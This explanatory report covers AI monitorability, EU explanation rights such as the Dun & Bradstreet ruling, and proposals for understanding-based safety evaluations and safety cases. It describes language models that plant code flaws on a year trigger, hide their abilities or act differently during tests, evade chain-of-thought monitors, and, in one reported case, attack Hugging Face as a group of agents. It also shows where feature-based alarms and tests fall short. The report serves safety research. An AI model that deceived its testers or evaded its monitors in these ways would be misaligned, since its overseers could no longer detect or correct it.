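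OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, the requirement covers all other tool use too. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule for people who do not yet have an explanation, because the activity stops while they look for one. Before a release, by contrast, a developer can usually postpone the decision until it has an explanation.

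### A model whose reasoning is harder to read

Monitoring of this kind works only if a model's chain of thought reveals what the model is doing. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues put their names to a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but fragile. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought, compared with earlier models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output.

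OpenAI cautions that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so. The researchers saw no sign that it hid its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and they found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. So Astra may misbehave less often but be harder to catch or explain when it does.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the network can do more computation before it produces any text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

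If that happened, three investigators with the same skill, time and access as METR's team could learn less about a new model than they had learned about the old one. Developer B's two-week estimate could be wrong for the same reason.

When many agents attack, the loss would hinder explanation more than detection. Suppose a monitor detected misbehaviour in only 1% of transcripts, each independently of the others. It would miss a single attacker 99 times in 100. With 700 attackers, it would raise at least one alarm more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>700</sup>), but investigators would have only about seven revealing transcripts to help them work out the agents' reasons.

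## European law on understanding by overseers and explanation on request

OpenAI itself chose the rule that staff should pause an agent after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. In the European Union, legislation determines who must be able to oversee certain AI systems while they run and who can demand an explanation afterwards. The main laws are the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018.

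The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use for hiring or assessing credit. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that the classification depends on what a system is for and how people use it. The duties would therefore probably not apply to Developer B's chat model when it answers a nurse's general questions, but they would apply to the program that ranked the job applicant April tenth. In the Act's terms, the program's developer is its *provider* and the firm that uses it for hiring is a *deployer*.

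| Provision | Who should understand | What they should understand | What the duty requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | The system's output | The provider makes the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its capacities and limitations, and its output | The provider enables them to understand |
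| AI Act, Article 26 | The same people | Not stated | The deployer chooses people who have the necessary competence |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer explains on request |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person affected by a fully automated decision | The logic involved | The company responsible for the data explains on request |

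### Enabled overseers and competent overseers

The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the current wording on transparency, requires providers to supply instructions that deployers can comprehend. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, what might reduce it, and any known or foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical means the system has of providing information that helps explain its output. A provider whose system has no such means can presumably omit this description, as long as deployers can still interpret the output.

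A provider can learn much of this from tests. Suppose it reports in the instructions that its hiring program puts an unsuitable person in the top ten 6% of the time, and does worse with people who have had a career break. A hiring manager who knows this understands an important limitation of the program, even if nobody can explain how the network ranks applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

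"Enabled" is ambiguous in the same way as B's claim that it can explain its refusals. It could mean that the overseer has the ability now or only that she could acquire it. The weaker meaning suits the provider's position, since a provider may never meet the overseers. But Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and an overseer who hasn't read the manual can't do that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes the stronger view, that effective oversight includes ensuring that overseers properly understand the system's capacities and limitations.

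The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. So when the legislators wanted to, they could require an actual check and not just the ability to make one. This check, however, concerns the match and not how the network produced it.

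The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to a general requirement that somebody understand the program. Deployers must assign oversight to people who "have" the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must already be competent, but the article doesn't say in what. An experienced recruiter, for example, may judge applicants very well and know nothing about the program.

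It seems best to read the two articles together. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes a sequence in which the provider builds the tools for oversight and the deployer then assigns competent people to use them. The "necessary" competence should include an understanding of the program's capacities and limitations, because otherwise there would be little point in enabling overseers to gain that understanding. Practice may fall well short of this. IAPP reports that firms point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have met the duty.

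### What the 2026 amendment changed

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties through European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, apply from 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

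It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that the postponement covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it already applies. But the rules for which systems count as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a firm might argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

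### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The GDPR's right to an explanation is already in force, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

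The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that this would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 the court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. That ruling became final, but the agency gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

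The agency had shown her a score that indicated very good credit. But she had apparently been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month, so the explanation she received could hardly explain that assessment.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

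The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice, in essence, whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The Court answered that she is entitled to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of both. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

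The Court reasoned that the GDPR gives people the right to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and that this right would not fully protect them if they could not first understand the reasons for the decision.

The Court thus distinguished a full record of the calculation from an account of it. It also required an explanation that its recipient could follow, so CK would be entitled to one even if the agency's mathematicians found the formula clear.

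The explanation must also describe what the agency "actually applied", so being easy to follow is not enough. "Equal weighting" is simple, but it apparently didn't describe the assessment that led to the refusal. If the Viennese court confirms that the two results differed, the agency must explain the difference. Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would fail the same standard, however clearly Claude put it.

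Trade secrets may limit what the person sees. A company that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A judge might therefore understand a decision better than the person it affects. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

### Explaining a decision by running the program again

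The Court suggested that the Viennese court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This would help a company whose network nobody can explain, because the company can get this information just by running the network again with different data.

Suppose a lender's network uses ten facts about each applicant, and each fact has five possible values. There are 40 ways to change one fact, and the lender can try them all within seconds. It could then truthfully tell a rejected applicant that it would have accepted her with a different postcode or one more year in her job. She could use this to contest the decision, even though nobody at the lender has an account of how the network reached it.

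Those 40 runs might miss a lot, because there are about 9.8 million combinations of the ten facts (5<sup>10</sup>) and some changes may matter only when they occur together. A few variations can come close to revealing the whole procedure of a simple scoring formula, but they may reveal very little about a network. The Court's remark concerned whether such information would be transparent and intelligible, but it is doubtful that a list of variations always explains the "procedure and principles actually applied" too.

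According to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data a company used "and how". The corresponding sentence of the judgment omits "and how". The release isn't binding, but the ruling itself also seems to require the "how", since it refers to the procedure by which the company used the data. A list of variations explains that procedure only in part.

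The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request, and two more if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary. The company therefore does not need to hold an explanation when it makes each decision. Three specialists who needed two weeks, like those at B, would finish in time. But if their estimate was wrong, the company could not use the network's complexity as an excuse, so it bears the risk of relying on an account that nobody had yet derived.

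Other articles of the GDPR require the company to inform people about the logic of its automated decisions even if nobody asks. It must therefore have at least a general account ready, even if it works out the details of individual cases later.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act cover partly different situations. If the hiring program rejects April without human involvement, she can use the GDPR provision. If a manager rejects her after reading the ranking, she may need Article 86. Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

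The firm might reply that it interviews the top eight applicants, that the program ranked her tenth, and that the manager saw no reason to depart from the ranking. This explains the program's role but not why it ranked her tenth. The European consumer organisation BEUC would want more, since its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. April could hardly do that without knowing what had counted against her.

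### An explainable system that nobody understands

A definition from requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a piece of software has to do and how well, shows how little a duty of this kind might demand. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) bases the definition on a review of 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. Under it, a system is explainable in some aspect, to a given addressee in a given context, if and only if some explainer enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context by giving them certain information.

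The letters make the claim more definite than "we could find out". *X* might be the reasons for a refusal or only the system's accuracy, and *A* might be a nurse or an engineer. The context includes how much time people have and how much is at stake. So B's model might not be explainable to a hospital that calls this afternoon, but might be to the same hospital in a lawsuit next spring.

Under this definition, a system remains explainable even when *E* is not giving anyone the information, so explainability is in this respect a disposition. *E* can also be part of the system itself, so the explainer need not understand what it explains.

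Suppose a law required only that hiring programs be explainable in this sense. A firm buys a program with a button marked "Why?", which prints an explanation of any ranking. The provider has tested the explanations on thirty managers using a questionnaire, which Chazette and colleagues point out can measure understanding. After reading the explanations, the managers correctly predicted how changes to an application would alter its rank. The firm then receives 10,000 applications and nobody presses the button. The program is still explainable and the firm complies with the law, but neither the firm's staff nor the applicants understand any of the rankings. The provider did not need to run the test, because the definition requires only that the explanations would produce understanding if someone read them.

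This is not a flaw in the definition, because Chazette and colleagues wrote it to help engineers specify software. The duty in Article 13 has much the same structure, since a system can be transparent enough for a deployer to interpret even if the deployer never does. That is presumably why the Act also has rules about the people who oversee the system.

### Why the law does not demand more

Most explanations would go unread if the law required one for every decision. Suppose a firm ranks 10,000 applicants, 20 of them ask for an explanation, and each explanation takes an hour. Explaining only on request takes the firm 20 hours instead of 10,000, and everyone who wanted an explanation still receives one.

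Chazette and colleagues note that explanations also add to development costs, require extra components that make software harder to maintain, and risk revealing trade secrets or helping people game the system. They cite evidence that explanations can lead users to agree with a system's wrong suggestions. An overseer who received a fluent explanation with every ranking might therefore catch fewer errors.

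The weak wording of Article 14 also has a practical justification. A provider can write a clear manual and build a good tool, but it can't make a customer's staff learn from them. It would be unfair to hold the provider liable when a customer's hiring manager hasn't read the manual.

The Omnibus moved further towards duties of effort. The AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the skills needed to make informed decisions about using AI. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. The Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every provider and deployer and particularly burdened smaller companies. Legislators who won't require every firm to ensure AI literacy are unlikely to require every firm to hold an account of its network's reasoning.

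### Rights that few people use

A right to an explanation on request helps only people who ask for one. To ask, April must suspect that a program played a part in her rejection and know that she can demand an explanation. In an article on Article 86, AlgoSoc expects the new right to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

CK asked for an explanation, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment. The judgment did not end her case, because the Court only interprets EU law and the Viennese court still had to apply it. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a contract worth €10 a month, though many others may benefit from her doing so.

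Explaining decisions only on request also saves less work when more people use their right to an explanation. If all 10,000 applicants asked at once, the firm would need more than sixty people working full time to answer them within a month.

Individual explanations can also fail to reveal a fault that affects many people. If the program marks applicants down for career breaks, April may learn that a break lowered her rank, but she will not learn that most of the people affected are women, because she sees only her own case. The hiring manager sees all the rankings and could notice the pattern, but only if she knows to look for it.

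### Overseers who have only the manual

Suppose a manager has to deal with 200 applications before lunch. She has the manual and an interpretation tool, and a warning about automation bias appears whenever she logs in. The provider has arguably enabled her to do everything in Article 14 of the AI Act. She can override any of the system's rankings, but she accepts them all because she has no idea which ones to override.

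*Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address how a system's design and surroundings cause the bias. The manager's workload is one such cause. A provider can't reduce it, and another warning would not give her more time.

This objection is more serious than the one about requests. An applicant asks for an explanation after the decision, so an explanation the firm derives within a month can still help her contest it. But the manager has to recognise a bad ranking when she sees it, and a manual she could have read but did not will not help her. Article 26 should therefore mean that she must already understand the limitations of the program she oversees.

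A regulator could check this without anyone tracing the network. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* stresses the need for clear standards of effective oversight, and one such standard could be a short practical test. The regulator would show the manager twenty past rankings, five of which it knew to be faulty, and ask which five she would override. If she chose at random, she would pick the right five about once in 15,500 attempts.

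## Proposals to make understanding a condition of release

Some researchers have proposed that developers should have to pass a test of whether they understand their own model before they release it, or even before they train a larger one. A regulator can test a hiring manager with old rankings because it already knows which of them are faulty, but nobody has a list of a model's faults, so a developer's understanding is harder to test.

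### Hubinger's proposal

In March 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that evaluators check whether a developer understands what sort of model it has produced and why. The more capable the model, the more understanding the developer would have to show. OpenAI had just published the system card for GPT-4, which reported its tests of the model, including one of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Hubinger approved of such tests as a measure of what a model can do, and wanted the check on understanding added to them.

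His main reason was that a model might deceive its testers. To find deception in a finished model, testers have to outwit a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, whereas preventing deception during training may not require this. He also feared that regulators would settle on tests by outside auditors who see only a model's answers. If passing those tests were enough for a model to be considered safe, companies would have little reason to do more.

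A later experiment that Barez and colleagues describe supports his first worry. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training against it often made it harder to detect. An auditor whose test prompts all said 2023 would have missed it. Because the researchers trained the models to do this deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such behavior arises on its own.

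Hubinger developed the argument in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), which separates what a model could do if it tried from what it would try to do. Under a simple rule he sketched for training larger models, a developer may train the next model if trends in test results suggest that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Otherwise the developer must be confident that the model would not try. He also asked what must be true before anyone can trust the result of each kind of evaluation.

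| Kind of evaluation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Give the model tasks and observe it | The model is not adjusting its behaviour for the test |
| Train the model by rewarding success at the task, then test it | The model does not avoid the actions that would earn a reward |
| Train the model on examples of the task, then test it | The model cannot manipulate how training changes it |
| Test how well the developer understands the model | "???" |

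Hubinger expected the third kind to stay reliable for a long time. But training a model to do something mostly shows whether it can, not whether it would choose to. He thought only the fourth kind might give robust evidence about what a capable model would choose, and he put question marks in place of its assumption because nobody knew how to run such a test.

### Tests of a developer's understanding

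Hubinger wanted a test that didn't favour one research method. A developer could pass without tracing any circuits if, for example, it had a good argument for why its training process would produce a safe model. He also wanted the test to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and he was not sure anyone had ever understood a model that well. None of the existing techniques he considered seemed adequate.

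Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of which parts of a network matter for some behaviour. Researchers replace the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour survives. But a developer could pass without explaining anything by claiming that every part matters, because there would then be nothing to replace. In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter reported that Redwood Research was trying out a version that penalises large explanations and lets an adversary put back parts that the explanation calls irrelevant, to see whether they change the output.

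Hubinger thought that auditing games, in which teams search for an objective planted in a model, tested the investigators' tools more than anyone's understanding of a particular model. A third option was to ask developers to predict how their model would behave in new situations, but they could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one.

Testers also cannot stage some situations. In an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The model could easily check the factors by multiplying them. Because no tester can supply them, it could rule out a test whenever a prompt contained them.

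Hubinger also suggested asking developers to correct a fault only by removing training data. Adding examples of good behaviour may only hide a fault, but a developer who knows what to remove must know something about how the model learned the fault. The engineer at company A, for instance, would have to say which documents taught her model to refuse veterinary surgeons, and the refusals would have to disappear when the company retrained the model without those documents. Retraining a large model for each fault would cost too much, and Hubinger was unsure whether such a test would be necessary or sufficient.

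In follow-up comments he argued more generally that a test of understanding has the same weakness as a test of behaviour if it measures average performance over a narrow set of inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves on one question in a million, and its developer's account of it leaves this out. If the evaluators draw 10,000 questions at random, the account has a 99% chance of being right about all of them. Causal scrubbing has this problem too, because someone has to choose the inputs. Using all the training data would help, but the score would still be an average. Hubinger wanted assurance about the worst case, which the adversary in Redwood's version at least tries to find.

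### Before release or after a failure

Hubinger wanted evaluators to examine a developer's "ability to understand" its model, which developer B could claim to have already. But he also wanted them to check the developer's reasons for thinking the model is safe, and B cannot give reasons that depend on an account it doesn't have. His proposal therefore seems to require the developer to hold an account of the model's reasoning, so B would have to do its two weeks of work before the release.

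Hubinger suggested a weaker rule for use if AI improves slowly, under which developers would have to explain each failure after it happened. The rule requires only available understanding, although developers would have to prove they had it repeatedly by producing the explanations. B could release its model tomorrow and call in its three specialists when something went wrong. Hubinger hoped that a developer who had explained exactly why every past failure happened would understand enough to prevent a catastrophic one.

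Even this rule would be hard to satisfy. Six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR still disagreed about the agents' main motive. The rule also offers no protection if the first serious failure is unrecoverable, and Hubinger expected such failures to become possible eventually.

### Predicting a model without running it

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a stricter test in 2023. A government would give the developer a few hundred varied prompts. For each one, the developer would have to state how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. The developer's staff could not run the model, and they could not use another AI for help unless they could predict that AI equally well.

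These rules stop a developer from training a similar model and copying its answers. They would also stop a thief who can answer questions about a stolen network only by running it. Turner's test therefore requires an extreme form of held understanding. A's engineer can predict which questions the model will refuse, but she would fail the test because she can't predict the probability of every word in the refusal, even though the hospital doesn't need those probabilities.

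Turner allowed for some error, which he wanted to measure on a logarithmic scale and average over the prompts. If the model gives a token the probability *p* and the developer predicts *q*, a simple measure of this kind is the average of

|ln *p* − ln *q*|

Suppose a developer's predictions are off by 0.1, or about 10%, on 299 prompts. On the last prompt, the model is 400 times as likely to produce a certain word as the developer predicted, an error of about 6. The average error is still only 0.12, so the developer may pass the test even if that word starts a set of dangerous instructions. Turner suggested giving important prompts more weight, but someone would have to know which ones were important.

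He admitted that the test might be too strict. He thought that passing it for even a two-layer language model with 6.3 million weights would probably take serious effort. He also saw an advantage in the strictness, because companies that wanted to sell their models would have to get better at predicting them and would prefer more predictable designs.

By the end of June 2023, Turner no longer thought that passing the test should be enough to permit a release. He later withdrew his support for the whole proposal because he had stopped believing that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would make the model deceptive.

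### A scan that finds most problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He envisioned an examination, similar to a brain scan, that would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, ways around the model's safeguards, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Developers would address any problems with further training and then scan the model again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

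A scanner is a tool for finding things out, so the goal mainly concerns available understanding. Using it before a release would give Anthropic some held understanding, though perhaps not much. A doctor can see a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works. Similarly, the company might learn that a model tends to lie without learning how it produces the lies, and that could still be enough to stop a release.

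Amodei did not want the law to require companies to scan their models yet, because it wasn't clear what it should require of them. He preferred a rule making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would not require understanding in either sense, since a company that did not use interpretability could comply by saying so.

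The word "most" is also a weakness in the goal, because a scan that found nine problems in ten might still miss deception if deceptive models are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

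As of October 2026, a little time remains to reach the goal. But the auditing tools that did best in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues did not use the model's internals, which doesn't suggest that the goal is close.

### Nanda's doubts and the pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was first author of the study that found the clock algorithm, doubts that such a scan will ever be reliable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether by looking inside the models or only at their behaviour. He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence.

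One of Nanda's reasons is that it is very hard to prove that something is absent. If researchers find no circuit for deception, he asks, how do they know they didn't miss it? He also asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. A company that made complete understanding a condition of release would have to answer this, and there is no agreed way to measure the percentage.

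*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) explains why Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses tasks that matter for safety and can be tested on today's models, and uses whatever method works best. Nanda's example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Without fully explaining how the model recognised tests, researchers found a pattern in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness and observe how the model behaved without it.

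Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast published by 80,000 Hours. In the interview, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, simple programs that learn to recognise one property in a model's activations. For the models that wrote insecure code in 2024, a probe was given one prompt that set off the habit and one that did not, and could tell which was which more than 99% of the time. Someone who uses such a probe learns something important about the model but does not get an account of its reasoning.

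### Replies from those who want complete accounts

Leo Gao and some other researchers still want to understand models completely. According to Barez and colleagues, they argue that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of future models, because a dangerous mechanism may be in the part that nobody has explained. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short, and he proposes to measure progress with loose tests that become stricter as methods improve. One test is whether people can predict when a feature will be active from its description. Another is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Other researchers are trying to build networks that are easier to understand from the start, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero, but it is unclear whether this will lead to complete accounts.

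A reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from that part and run it instead, leaving behind any deception in the other 0.1%. Nanda answered that this might help if anyone could do it, but that a system built from today's explanations could still contain things nobody has noticed. Researchers may label a feature slightly wrongly, for example, or ignore information in its exact strength. Many parts that make sense separately might also do something unexpected together. Another reader doubted that any existing explanation covered more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

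Even a small network can be hard to explain completely. The 2023 study that extended the clock algorithm to other groups seemed to explain how networks learn them. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2024 paper argued that this account was incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete and proposed a broader one. If regulators had required a complete account of these networks, they might have accepted the 2023 account in good faith.

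### Whether understanding makes models safer

All these proposals assume that developers who understand their models will release safer ones. Barez and colleagues conclude that this assumption is "largely untested". They expect researchers will need to study models' internals for some time, because behavioural tests miss some failures. But they warn that a partial account can create false confidence. A team that has examined a tenth of a network and found no circuit for deception should therefore limit its claim to that tenth.

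They also doubt that developers should have to wait for complete understanding, because waiting would delay a model's benefits and what people would learn from using it. They would generally let developers release models that meet carefully defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. This is reasonable for a chat model that recommends recipes, but it leaves open what to require of a model that could cause a catastrophe, the case that worried Hubinger.

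Researchers still have no generally accepted version of his test. Barez and colleagues count the lack of good evaluation methods among the field's most pressing problems. They propose judging explanations by several standards, including whether they are complete, stay the same when researchers repeat the analysis, and hold up in experiments on the network. But nobody has yet turned these standards into shared tests with known answers.

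To find out whether understanding makes models safer, researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without an account of a model. The tests by Sheshadri and colleagues don't settle this, because their agents got only clues, not an account, from tools that read activations. A fairer comparison would give one group of auditors a tested account of a model's refusals, like the one A's engineer has, and give another group only the model to question. Researchers could then see whether the first group found more faults in the same amount of time.

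## What safety cases and release decisions rely on

A company deciding whether to release a model has to rely on what it knows at the time. It can set out its reasons in a safety case so that someone else can check them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, under which a case covers a system only "for a given application in a given environment". A case for a model that answers nurses' questions in one hospital therefore doesn't cover the same model running an infusion pump.

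The writer of a safety case starts with one large claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence, such as a test result or a log. The argument explains why the large claim follows if the small ones are true. Suppose a company claims that its model will not seriously harm patients when one hospital's nurses ask it about medicines. The company supports this by claiming that the model gives a wrong dose in fewer than one answer in 10,000, and that a pharmacist checks every unusual dose before a nurse gives it. The evidence is a test of 50,000 questions and the hospital's pharmacy records. A careful reader can see, without running the model, that a wrong dose may look usual, in which case the pharmacist never checks it. To close this gap, the company has to add a claim about such doses or weaken the large claim.

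*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two further choices that safety engineers make at the start. They draw a boundary around the system to settle which risks the designer must address, and they state the conditions under which the system will operate. If A leaves the hospital's own software outside the boundary, nobody may notice that this software cuts off the last line of each answer, where the warnings are. Long doubts that these methods carry over easily to very capable AI, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a boundary around each separate agent would have left out the message board through which the agents cooperated.

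In some older industries, someone other than the writer judges the safety case. The operator of a British nuclear plant, for example, writes one, and a government regulator decides whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the practice of such industries with the much newer practice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the modest duty that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Developer B could say it meets this duty because it could produce an explanation in two weeks. Requiring a written safety case settles whether the explanation must already exist, because nobody can judge an explanation until it is written down.

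### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases, based on imaginary evidence, for models far more capable than those of the time. Anthropic explains that the simplest argument for a model's safety is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. In the sketches, Anthropic assumes that this argument no longer works and that the developer can't rule out that the model is able to sabotage the company's work, behave differently when it recognises a test, or undermine the programs that monitor it.

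One of the sketches relies on looking inside the model. It makes two main claims:

- The model can't carry out sabotage or undermine oversight without setting off an alarm based on its features.
- The model can't adjust its behaviour to whether it is in a test without the developer finding out.

To build the alarm, the developer would split the activations of every layer into features and list human concepts connected with sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. A weaker model, which the developer has less reason to distrust, would label the features, and people would examine the ones that matched the list. They would treat a feature for deception as a moderate concern and a feature for intent to carry out a harmful plan as a high one. Once the model was in use, any activation of a high-concern feature would end the session. If this happened more than a handful of times, the developer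 would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

The developer would have to show that the alarm works by testing it on three models that researchers had deliberately made malicious in different ways. Features of high concern would have to activate every time one of these models misbehaved and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching these features off would have to stop the misbehaviour, which would show that they help cause it.

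The method might still have missed an important feature. To reduce this risk, the developer would estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden trigger, and how many times a feature must occur for the method to learn it. Suppose the estimates were 250 and 50. A fifth of the training data would contain 50 of the 250 examples on average, so the developer would have to run the method on at least that much, and preferably more. Anthropic expects deliberate planting to need fewer examples than a fault that arises by accident, so a method that catches planted triggers should catch accidental faults too.

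Checking whether a model hides its abilities during tests requires a different experiment. Researchers would look for features that track whether the model treats a statement as true. They would then give it the same task twice, telling it once that this was a test and once that it was talking unobserved to a real person, and adjust those features so that it accepted what they said. If it scored clearly better when it accepted that nobody was watching, it had been hiding its abilities during tests. In the simpler experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda cites, researchers only suppressed the model's recognition of tests.

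Finally, a team of attackers would try to build a malicious model that evades the whole procedure, and a team of defenders would try to catch it. The developer would never use the features in training, because a model trained on them might learn not to activate them.

An alarm based on a model's features doesn't require an account of the model's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't assume that the features correctly describe how the model computes its answers. It would rely on experiments to show that the alarm goes off when it should, and the alarm can be useful even if no one knows what caused the problem it detects.

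Anthropic thinks that none of its three sketches fully succeeds, and it lists several unproven assumptions behind this one. There may be no set of features that activates in every harmful plan but stays off in harmless use. The feature for harmful intent, for example, would probably activate whenever the model wrote about a villain such as Voldemort. Features might also change over a long conversation. A model might notice something odd when researchers push it into accepting a statement. Ruling out missing features might take an impractical number of training examples, and real malice might arise quite differently from how it did in the three test models. If only a very capable model could label the subtlest features, the developer would have to trust a model that might itself be deceptive.

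There is also no agreed rule for deciding who has won the contest between attackers and defenders. Defenders who lose once, improve, and then win every later round may only have learned to beat those particular attackers.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI wants safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

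The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning, not release. Under these guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and have a system that automatically pauses a run after a serious alert. They should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress.

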